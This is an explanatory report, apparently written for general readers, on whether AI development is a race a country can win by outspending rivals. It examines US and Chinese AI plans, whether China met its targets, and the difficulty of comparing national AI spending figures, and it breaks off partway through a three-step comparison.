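# Is AI development a race a country can win by spending more? China's AI plan and what outside experts make of it

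## What does it mean to call AI development a race?

Politicians, company leaders and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between countries, usually the United States and China. Taken strictly, "AI race" means that countries are competing for a prize that goes wholly or mostly to whoever is first. Governments and companies use this claim to justify spending. If only the winner gets anything, a country that holds back spending risks losing everything, so almost any budget seems justified.

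A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, finds the race metaphor unsatisfactory because a race suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. Whether AI development has these depends on what the countries are competing to do, and people use "race" to mean several different things.

### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It can lose that status as newer models are released. Developers train a model by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data while an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build frontier models in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the leading Chinese developers.

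*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI. Most of it comes from specialised chips, the best known of which are from the American company Nvidia. Companies install these chips in data centers that need very large amounts of electricity. A developer pays for compute to train a model and again every time somebody uses it.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (also called weights) anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access. According to *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, most of China's leading models are open and most of the top American ones are closed. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back, so a rival country can use the model as freely as anyone else.

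*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, which is roughly the definition Brookings uses. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by the American security analysts Kahl and Mitre, defines it more strictly, as a hypothetical AI able to outthink the smartest humans. This difference is a practical problem for anyone who treats AGI as the finish line, because one country could claim to have reached it while the other denied it.

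*Export controls* are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or access to computing power abroad. A country spends to speed up its own AI development and uses export controls to try to slow a rival's. The United States restricts sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, though it has since relaxed the rules for one chip, the H200. Brookings reports that Beijing then limited imports to give its own chip industry priority.

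### The claim in official use

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), whose full title begins with "Winning the Race", is the fullest official statement of the claim that AI development is a race. It opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the introduction, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan compares this race to the space race and says America must win it too.

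The plan has three parts. Under innovation, federal agencies are to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to send AI-related funds. Under infrastructure, the government is to speed up permits, provide federal land for data centers and expand the electricity grid. Under diplomacy, it is to help companies sell American chips, models and software to allies while tightening controls on chips for adversaries. The White House expects the private sector to lead and the government to create the right conditions, so in the American version of the argument, "spending more" mainly means that companies spend more.

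President Trump presented the plan on July 23, 2025, at an event called "Winning the AI Race". He said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025). He said US policy from that day would be to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI. He also said that America was already far ahead of China and that he got along very well with the Chinese government. That day he signed orders to speed up data center permits and to finance technology exports, among other things, according to Michigan Public's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025).

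In the same speech, Trump used the race to justify policies that have little to do with budgets. He argued that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every book and article their models learn from, because China does not make its developers pay. He also wanted one federal standard instead of fifty sets of state rules, so that no single state could delay the industry.

American officials have kept using the claim, lately in stronger words. In July 2026 Trump set the goal of being the "number one superpower" in AI while promoting a scheme under which technology companies pay for the power their data centers use, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA* (2026). In September he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown. He was responding to public resistance to AI and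 data centers. Roytburg's *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026), a report for Fortune, cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans opposed a new data center in their community. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, in remarks carried by *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

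Democrats make the claim too. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, warning that a country behind China on AI would fall behind "everywhere", from the economy to education. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a congressional hearing in June 2026 at which both parties supported keeping the American lead.

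### Four contests under one word

*The Myth of the AI Race*, a January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, criticizes the US government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Yet the government's own documents list several goals. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the order on technology exports that Trump signed at the launch, calls for America to lead in frontier AI and for the world to adopt American technology. A country could achieve one without the other. Kahl and Mitre count five races, including a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should want to avoid. Four contests matter most to the question of spending.

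**Building the most capable model.** The White House wants America to have the most powerful AI systems in the world. A country wins in this sense if its best model outperforms all others across a broad range of tasks. One country may lead at any moment, but the next release can end that lead, so the ordinary contest between models has no end. People usually name AGI as the finish line, though some people choose recursive self-improvement, the point where AI builds better AI and progress might feed on itself. Both are less clear than the goals of earlier races. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, written the week of Trump's speech, contrasts AI with building an atomic bomb before Hitler or putting a man on the Moon, goals that anyone could understand and check. Reaching AGI first would also settle the race only if the country that came second got little or nothing from its own AGI, and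 that claim needs separate evidence.

**Using AI most widely.** A model adds to national income only when people put it to work. In its action plan, the White House concedes that slow adoption, and not necessarily the technology, is what now holds AI back, especially in large, established organisations such as those in health care. Within a country's borders, winning would mean higher productivity, which both countries can have at once, and a hospital or factory never finishes adopting AI. Competition for users abroad is closer to a true rivalry, since a customer who builds on one country's systems may not buy the other's. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, as saying that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses its "tech stack", meaning the chips, data centers, models and software taken together. That market share could be measured, but it could also fall after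 it had risen. China has its own policies for spreading AI through its economy, and Brookings argues that Chinese developers put adoption, efficiency and AI in physical products ahead of a sprint to AGI.

**Making the whole supply chain at home.** AI depends on chips, the machines that make them, and electricity. A country wins this contest when no foreign government can cut off its supply. The White House wants chip manufacturing back on American soil and data centers free of adversaries' technology. It also worries that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China built out its grid quickly. Self-sufficiency has a rough threshold, though it moves as chips improve. Both countries could reach it, in either order, and each would lose only a means of putting pressure on the other. The plan credits near-monopolies on many steps of chipmaking to America "and close allies"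 together, so the United States relies on foreign partners even where its side is ahead.

**Military use.** The action plan calls for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to keep America's global military preeminence. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that "speed wins". Winning could mean prevailing in a war or being strong enough to deter one. Both are possible, but neither ends the competition, because the other side keeps developing weapons. According to Arbel and Tokson, a lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability ever to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation so credibly that it accepts permanent subordination. Few people who talk about winning the race say they mean any of these outcomes.

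Military use also shows that a country can lead in one contest without leading in another. Ukraine is not among the leading builders of frontier models, but *Who is winning the AI race*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, calls it the world's fastest adopter of AI on the battlefield. Drones that navigate and strike autonomously through Russian jamming have raised strike success there from as low as 20 percent to as high as 80 percent.

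The contests do affect one another. Better chips help to train better models, and a better model may be easier to sell or more useful to an army. But money buys different things in each: compute for model builders, retraining and new equipment for firms that adopt AI, factories and power stations for the supply chain, and procurement and testing for the military. A promise to outspend China therefore means little unless it is clear which of these the money is for.

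### The argument for spending more

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, sums up the thinking in Washington, of which he is partly critical. On this view America and China are in a decisive race for AGI, and whoever finishes first wins a permanent strategic advantage. The only rational course is then to accelerate as much as possible while denying China chips and technology. Written out in full, the case for spending more rests on five premises:

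1. Being first brings a large and lasting advantage.
2. The rival is trying to be first.
3. Money buys a lead.
4. The rival cannot cheaply follow, or match the spending.
5. The gain exceeds the costs, including the risks that come from haste.

Premise 1 contains two claims, one about how large the winner's advantage would be and one about how long it would last. An advantage could be huge but last only six months, or be modest but last for decades. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter depends on the advantage being both large and lasting.

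Premise 2 is about the rival's aims, and it must be true of the same contest as premise 1. If the prize lies in AGI, evidence that China is installing AI in its factories does not show that China is pursuing that prize.

Premise 3 holds only if the next hundred billion dollars produces better AI, rather than just raising the price of the same chips or building data centers that wait for electricity. The fact that frontier models are expensive to build isn't enough to show this.

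A rival can make premise 4 false in two ways. It can follow cheaply, by downloading open-weight models, spying, or using *distillation* (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). Or it can raise its own spending until the gap returns to its earlier size. The White House is evidently aware of the first danger, since its action plan mentions stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation and investment. Export controls are partly an attempt to use the law to make premise 4 true.

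Premise 5 compares the gain with all the downsides, including the loss of other uses for the money and a higher risk of accidents, misuse or war because of hurry. Hegseth has asserted a version of this premise. In an order on military AI quoted by Arbel and Tokson, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend.

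A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Let *V* be the value of being first instead of second, and Δ*p* the amount by which extra spending raises the chance of being first, once the rival has reacted. Let *C* be the extra money and *R* the expected harm from the added haste. The spending is worthwhile, on this argument, only if

Δ*p* × *V* > *C* + *R*.

Suppose that being first is worth $10 trillion, and that spending an extra $300 billion raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 55 percent. The expected gain is $500 billion, so the spending is worthwhile as long as rushing adds less than $200 billion in harm. But if the rival responds by spending more too, and the country's chance ends up at 51 percent, the expected gain drops to $100 billion. The country then has an expected loss of $200 billion, even if rushing does no harm.

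The other premises also affect Δ*p* or *V*. Δ*p* is close to zero if money does not buy capability, or if the rival was never trying to be first, since the country would then probably have come first anyway. *V* shrinks if the rival can copy the winner within months. The conclusion therefore fails if any of the five premises is false. A government might still have good reasons to pay for AI, such as better hospitals or more productive factories, but it would have to justify the spending by its benefits at home, as it does for a railway or a school.

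## What does China's AI plan say, and has it met its goals?

The second premise in the case for spending more is that the rival is trying to be first. For China, people usually cite the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the "2017 plan"), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. Four specialists in Chinese technology policy translated it into English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

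The 2017 plan uses the language of a race. In the opening lines, the State Council lists building China's "first-mover advantage" as one reason for the plan, and it goes on to call AI a new focus of international competition. The State Council also hoped that AI would revive economic growth and improve health care, pensions and other services for an ageing population. The plan acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed.

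### The targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council divided the plan into three steps. Each has a technical aim and two targets for industry size, one for the "core" AI industry and one for related industries.

| By | Technical aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications level with the world's most advanced | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
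| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications lead the world; China is its primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Each step also has a legal goal: ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, the beginnings of a system of AI law and safety assessment by 2025, and a more complete system by 2030.

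The plan's yuan figures are targets for industry output, meaning the amount of AI business that companies should be doing by a given year, not government budgets. The target for 2030 is 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion. The government can't meet these targets simply by spending, because companies have to find customers.

The plan's chapter on resources contains no total budget. The State Council calls for funding that the state guides and the market dominates. Public money should support basic research, shared technologies, research bases and demonstration projects, while small companies and startups get tax breaks. Private investors should supply much of the rest. One tool for this is the *guidance fund*, a state-backed investment fund meant to draw private money into favoured industries.

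### The later policies put more weight on using AI

Eight years later, the government had shifted its emphasis from inventing AI to using it. In its AI Plus policy, published in August 2025, the State Council (2025) called for spreading AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It set no yuan target for the industry, saying only that the core industries of the "intelligent economy" should grow rapidly. Its numerical targets are for adoption. The penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents" should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Some secondary accounts give 2029 for the 90 percent target, but the Chinese original, 国务院 (2025), gives 2030.

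A smart terminal is a device with AI built in. The State Council's examples include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, household devices and wearables. An agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user. In the Chinese text, a word meaning "and so on" follows the devices and agents, so the list of products is open-ended. The State Council did not explain what the percentages measure, and readers have interpreted them differently. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, took the 70 percent to mean adoption in the six fields. The newsletter Geopolitechs took it as a share of China's people, for whom AI assistants would become as ordinary as mobile payments.

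The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is China's general economic plan for 2026 to 2030. It calls for full implementation of AI Plus, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. His count appears in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short comments by specialists.

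On chips, the new plan calls for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees the plan more as an attempt to strengthen both chips and everything around them, including software, data and computing centers, than as a single target for chip performance or capacity. The plan's measures on computing power include very large clusters of AI chips, government purchases of computing services and cheaper compute for small companies.

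The government also wants a national network that sends computing jobs to data centers with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China reads this as a response to American export controls. She argues that chipmaking is now an engineering problem that the state can do little to speed up, but that officials can get more work out of the chips China already has. By a state-backed think tank's measure, only about 28 percent of Chinese computing runs through cloud services, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Many Chinese agencies and state companies run their own small data centers, which use scarce chips less efficiently.

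The new plan barely mentions AGI. The writer Johanna Costigan found a single phrase in it encouraging exploration of paths toward "general-purpose AI", and no mention of AGI in the government's work report for 2026. She notes that the Chinese term suggests a tool with many uses more than a humanlike mind.

China has continued to emphasise adoption. In late 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on economic modernisation that again stress carrying out AI Plus in full, according to *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026), an article in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报).

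### How a central plan becomes local action

A State Council plan mainly signals to officials and companies what the leadership will reward. They then write most of the detailed programmes themselves.

Ministries usually act first, and by January 2018 the industry ministry had issued a three-year action plan to carry out the 2017 plan, with some concrete measures of progress, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). For research, the State Council had chosen what it called a "1 + N" structure, with one new megaproject on AI theory and common technologies alongside the many existing science programmes. Officials then turned "breakthroughs" into testable specifications for research teams. The megaproject's first call for proposals for 2020, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, included the task of building a brain-inspired neural network with at least a million or so artificial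 neurons. The team also had to cut the labelled data needed for a given performance by a factor of about ten.

Under AI Plus, ministries have written plans for separate sectors. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the plans for manufacturing and energy. The goals of the manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, include selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises and making deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing. The energy plan, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission*, includes research platforms and training bases.

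Jiangsu, a manufacturing province on the east coast, had its own AI plan by May 2018, ten months after the State Council's. In the covering notice to 江苏省经济和信息化委员会's *江苏省新一代人工智能产业发展实施意见* (2018), provincial officials cite the State Council's plan and the industry ministry's as their reasons for writing it.

Local governments also compete, so targets can rise as they pass from the national government to local ones. In December 2025, Chongqing, a southwestern municipality with the rank of a province, promised that penetration of smart devices and agents would pass 70 percent in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80 percent in 2027. Both figures are in its action plan, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025).

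Much of the practical support appears in local plans. In July 2026 Chongqing issued a five-year AI plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). By 2030, the city wants to raise the number of its AI companies from 392 to 1,000 and its AI computing capacity from 30,000 to 150,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). It offers vouchers for renting computing power, encourages investors to set up AI funds, and supports cheap office space for one-person companies.

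The biggest cities compete over the size of their AI industries. Shanghai estimated that its AI industry was worth more than 550 billion yuan in 2025 and credited its policies for the growth (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025*, 2026). Beijing then set the same figure as its target for 2026 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan*, 2026).

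This competition can waste money. Schaefer writes that local governments raced to build data centers to meet regional targets, often without checking whether the grid could power them or anyone needed them. Local officials responded too strongly to the central government's signal because they could meet a capacity target whether or not anyone used the data centers. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, the central government takes back some control by calling for the "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure.

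Finally, the state gives selected companies particular fields to develop. ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* lists four leaders of "national AI open innovation platforms": Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice. The platforms are meant to pool resources and bring products to market faster. The industry ministry also publishes lists of technical tasks for which companies can apply. For 2025, a province could normally nominate up to 50 projects, and one company could lead no more than three applications, according to 工业和信息化部办公厅's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025).

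Much of the pressure on companies is indirect. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, also writing for DigiChina, describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 percent price advantage when officials compare bids for government contracts. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half at some data centers that use Chinese AI chips. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the government had finished the new plan, because public-sector customers increasingly expect it. So a Chinese plan can change what companies do without ordering them to build anything, and without a budget showing how much the change cost.

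### Scoring the 2020 and 2025 goals

Most of the technical goals are too vague to assess. The State Council did not say what would count as a "major breakthrough", or which measure would show that China was level with the leaders. One goal for 2025 was for some technologies to lead the world, but the State Council wrote in the same plan that China already led in voice and visual recognition, so by its own account China had met this goal in 2017. The 2030 goal is also vague, because a "primary innovation center" could be the country with the best models, the most researchers or the most widely used products.

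The legal goals are easier to check, though the word "initial" makes them easy to meet. By August 2025 China had safety assessment and filing systems for AI, which the State Council wanted to improve. Broader legislation was still to come. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main planning agency, said at a press conference in July 2026 that the government would speed up its work on AI legislation, according to *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (朱 and 张, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster.

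A vice minister of industry put China's core AI industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. This was about a third of the 150 billion yuan target for 2020. The industry would have had to triple in a year to reach the target, so China probably missed it unless officials changed what they counted.

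In December 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, expected China's core AI industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan that year, according to Xinhua's *Research institute* (2025). Later that month, a ministry conference put it at more than 1 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025). Industry minister Li Lecheng confirmed the higher figure in March 2026, in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). By that figure, China reached three times its 2025 target and passed its 2030 target five years early.

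The early and late figures may not measure the same thing. Growth from 51 billion to 1.2 trillion yuan in six years averages about 69 percent a year. The 经济日报 article puts growth in 2025 at about 40 percent, which would make the industry worth roughly 860 billion yuan in 2024. But Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) puts the capital's core industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, half of the national total, which would make that total about 700 billion.

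The city figures are also hard to reconcile. Shanghai's 550 billion yuan would be 46 percent of the national total for 2025. If Beijing still had its half, only 4 percent would remain for the rest of China, including Shenzhen, home of Tencent, and Hangzhou, home of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Shanghai is probably counting more than the core industry, or Beijing's share has fallen sharply. The State Council did not define "core" alongside its targets, so a local government that wants to report success can choose its own definition.

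It is even harder to tell whether China met its target for related industries, 5 trillion yuan by 2025. At the July press conference, Wang said that China's "AI-related industries" had exceeded 1 trillion yuan in 2025, according to 朱 and 张. Wang was probably referring to what the industry ministry calls the core industry. If the phrase is taken literally, China missed the target by a wide margin. The core figure is good evidence that Chinese AI companies have grown a great deal since 2017, but it doesn't show whether the plan caused that growth. The industry also grew in other countries after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, five years after the State Council set its targets.

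### What does the 80 percent figure count?

In December 2026 Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported, citing the NDRC, that the overall penetration rate of AI in China's key industries had passed 80 percent. Wang had already given the same figure in July. Neither report explains which industries are "key", what share of an industry must use AI before it counts, or whether one chatbot in a company's customer service department is enough. The NDRC also promotes AI Plus and has set up more than 30 national bases for testing AI applications, so it is reporting on the success of its own policy.

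Other official figures for manufacturing are much lower. By the end of September 2026, just over 30 percent of manufacturers above an official size threshold used AI, according to a researcher at a state institute quoted in 经济日报. Only 10.6 percent used large models, the technology behind chatbots and most recent progress in AI. For the uses officials consider most important in these factories, the adoption rate was 34.2 percent in the first half of the year. AI is far more common in the most advanced "smart factories", which use it in over 70 percent of business tasks.

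The figures can all be true if they count different things. Suppose there are ten key industries with 1,000 companies each, and that 300 companies use AI for something in each of eight industries and none do in the other two. AI would then have reached 80 percent of the industries but only 24 percent of the companies. The NDRC may use some other method, such as looking only at leading companies. Without a published method, the 80 percent figure is compatible with almost any level of everyday use.

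It also does not show that China has met the AI Plus target of 70 percent early, because that target is for devices and agents. Lin reads the target as adoption in the six fields. The NDRC's figure would show that China had met it only if the figure's key industries matched those fields, and nobody has shown that they do. If the target is a share of people, China is still short of it, since the 经济日报 article puts the number of generative AI users at over 700 million, about half the population. If it is a share of devices, China may reach it largely as people replace their old phones. According to 朱 and 张, the NDRC expected AI phones and computers to outsell other models for the first time in 2026, although the older devices will stay in use for years.

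The people who study or run the programme describe a lot of unfinished work. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that strict requirements for data and reliability, varied production conditions and cost make AI hard to deploy widely in factories (*Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026). In November 2026 Wang said the NDRC would add detail to its plans for key industries and draw up a guide for classifying AI uses, according to the business outlet Yicai (第一财经, *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案*, 2026).

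Local officials do not seem to have a way to measure the intelligent economy yet either. Chongqing's five-year plan sets a 2030 target of 90 percent for the penetration of smart devices and agents, but has a dash where the 2025 level should be. The 2025 figure for the size of the intelligent economy's core industries is also a dash. On the last page, the city government promises to build a statistical system for the intelligent economy, following instructions from the central government.

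## How much do China, the United States and others spend on AI?

The case for racing depends on one country outspending another, but the published totals are hard to compare. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centers. Two months later, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* cited a forecast of $794 billion for capital spending by America's largest cloud companies. The American figure is a little under three times the Chinese one, but it covers a single year, while the Chinese figure covers five. It also includes some spending unrelated to AI, and the Chinese figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba.

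### Five kinds of money

Governments fund AI research from their budgets without expecting the money back, and the total depends on which projects officials count. NITRD, the US government's programme for coordinating computing research, separates projects that are mainly about AI from projects in other fields that also involve it. The American total is larger if it includes both.

Guidance funds, which CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* describes as public-private, buy shares in companies and are meant to make a profit. When officials announce a fund's size, they usually mean the amount they hope to raise, and many funds raise less.

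Bank loans must be repaid, and a credit line is only permission to borrow. Chinese banks had 3.27 trillion yuan in outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology companies at the end of 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. That total covers every sort of technology and built up over many years, so the companies borrowed much less than that in 2024 itself.

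Companies' capital spending covers lasting assets such as data centers and chips. It is now by far the largest of the five, but companies seldom report how much of it is for AI.

Venture capital firms and other private investors put money into young companies in exchange for shares. A developer such as OpenAI spends much of that money on computing power from cloud companies, which build data centers to meet the demand. Adding venture capital to the cloud companies' capital spending therefore counts some of the money twice.

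Any of these sums can also be money promised rather than spent. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project, which planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centers by 2029, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey. They would meet that plan by investing $100 billion, a fifth of the larger sum.

### China

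In 2019, CSET estimated that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, not the tens of billions some people had suggested. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and the data center boom.

Guidance funds have invested larger sums. Stanford HAI puts their investments at $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023. About $184 billion of that went to AI companies, an average of $7.7 billion a year. But Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* gives the same $912 billion total for a single decade, which would make the AI portion about $18 billion a year. The money came from taxes, land sales and state-owned partners.

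The state's share of venture funding has grown because private investors pulled back after 2021. Government-led funds supplied 41 percent of the capital in Chinese investment funds in 2023, up from 30 percent in 2020, according to Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*. With state-owned companies included, the figure for 2023 was 78 percent.

In March 2025 China's government announced a national venture guidance fund that it hopes will raise $138 billion over its life, much of it from local governments and private investors. The fund covers several advanced technologies, and *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) names robotics as a key target. A smaller fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion), which started the same year, is only for the AI industry, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital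 investment*.

The $295 billion plan would be bigger than either. Bloomberg's sources said the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the chips and other technology. Government bonds and state investment funds would supply most of the money. The discussions were at an early stage, and the details could change. If the government included related work on the power grid, the total could be 5 trillion yuan or more.

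The figure may also be old. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that in January 2025 officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment in data infrastructure over five years. They said the construction would "drive" this much investment in total, which sounds more like a forecast of everybody's spending than a government budget. If the two figures describe the same programme, part of the money had probably been spent before Bloomberg's report.

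The best-known company pledge is Alibaba's, of more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan (about $19 billion) in the financial year that ended in March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2026). It spent another 67.7 billion yuan in the next three months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. At that rate it would spend about $40 billion in a full year, more than twice the yearly average it pledged. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has also raised its 2026 capital spending budget by at least 25 percent (Feng, 2026).

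*Examining China's AI Financing*, published by Rhodium Group in September 2026, has the best recent estimate of China's yearly AI spending. It forecasts capital spending of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It puts China's build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. The gap seems to have narrowed since 2025, when leading Chinese internet companies spent about a tenth as much as their American peers, according to a UBS estimate cited in Liu (2025), *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. However, the two estimates cover different companies.

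Rhodium Group surveyed 13 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the three big state telecoms operators. ByteDance is not one of the 13, but Rhodium Group calls ByteDance's plan the largest contributor to this year's growth, so the estimate must draw on more than the survey. The estimate also relies on companies' stated spending plans, and a chip shortage could still keep them from spending that much.

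State plans and company budgets overlap in China, so adding the $295 billion plan to Rhodium Group's estimate would count some data centers twice. China Mobile, for example, is one of the companies in the estimate and would also run data centers under the plan. It expected to spend 37.8 billion yuan on computing networks in 2026, 62 percent more than the year before, according to Yicai's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*.

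### The United States

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta do most of the American spending. In April 2026, Chan put their combined plans for the year at $650 billion. The companies then raised their budgets. By October, according to Fortune, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to about $740 billion.

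Part of this money is spent on things other than AI or in other countries, and Goldman Sachs' economists tried to correct for both. They counted only the hyperscalers' spending above its 2022 level as AI investment, because the bank's analysts believe that nearly all the growth since then has gone into AI. They then added other companies that invest heavily in AI and used the locations of announced projects to estimate the U.S. share. Their total for 2026 was $581 billion for the United States, or 1.8 percent of its economy, and about $1 trillion for the world. Some of their assumptions are hard to verify, but two other methods, one based on company profits and the other on trade and government data, gave similar totals.

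Federal spending is tiny by comparison. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, found 1,743 new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 that mentioned AI in their descriptions. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, a little under $3 billion a year. If the government used the contracts in full, it could pay up to $91.8 billion, nearly all of it through the Defense Department. The search misses AI that agencies bought under other descriptions. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year.

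Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. This 23-to-1 ratio makes China look much weaker than it is because it leaves out guidance funds, as Stanford HAI warns, and what Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own revenue. State investors have led some of the largest funding rounds for Chinese AI companies, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

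### Europe, the Gulf, India and Japan

Other countries have promised large sums, but investors and governments have committed much less. In February 2025 the European Commission said it aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, most of it private. That year, investors put $20.9 billion into AI companies across Europe, including $4.4 billion into French ones, by Stanford HAI's count. European governments, including Britain's, committed about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, of which France accounted for $320 million.

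Private investment in AI in 2025 was $4.1 billion in India, $2.0 billion in Saudi Arabia and $1.1 billion in Japan. These figures cover AI companies based in each country, so they exclude money that Gulf investors send abroad. For example, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is a partner in Stargate.

American companies have made some of the biggest pledges to these countries. Microsoft has promised $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India. Amazon has promised more than $35 billion there by 2030, though that figure includes logistics. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon's cloud business and the local company Humain have announced a $5 billion deal. A data center Microsoft builds in India is part of its capital spending, so adding these pledges to the American total would count the same money twice.

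### Making two headline figures comparable

China's $295 billion and America's $794 billion can be made roughly comparable in three steps.

1. **Use the same period.** The Chinese plan covers five years, so divide it by five. That gives $59 billion a year.
2. **Include the same kinds of spender.** The plan leaves out China's private companies, which do much of the country's spending. Replace it with Rhodium Group's estimate of $139 billion for 2026, which covers private companies and state telecoms operators.
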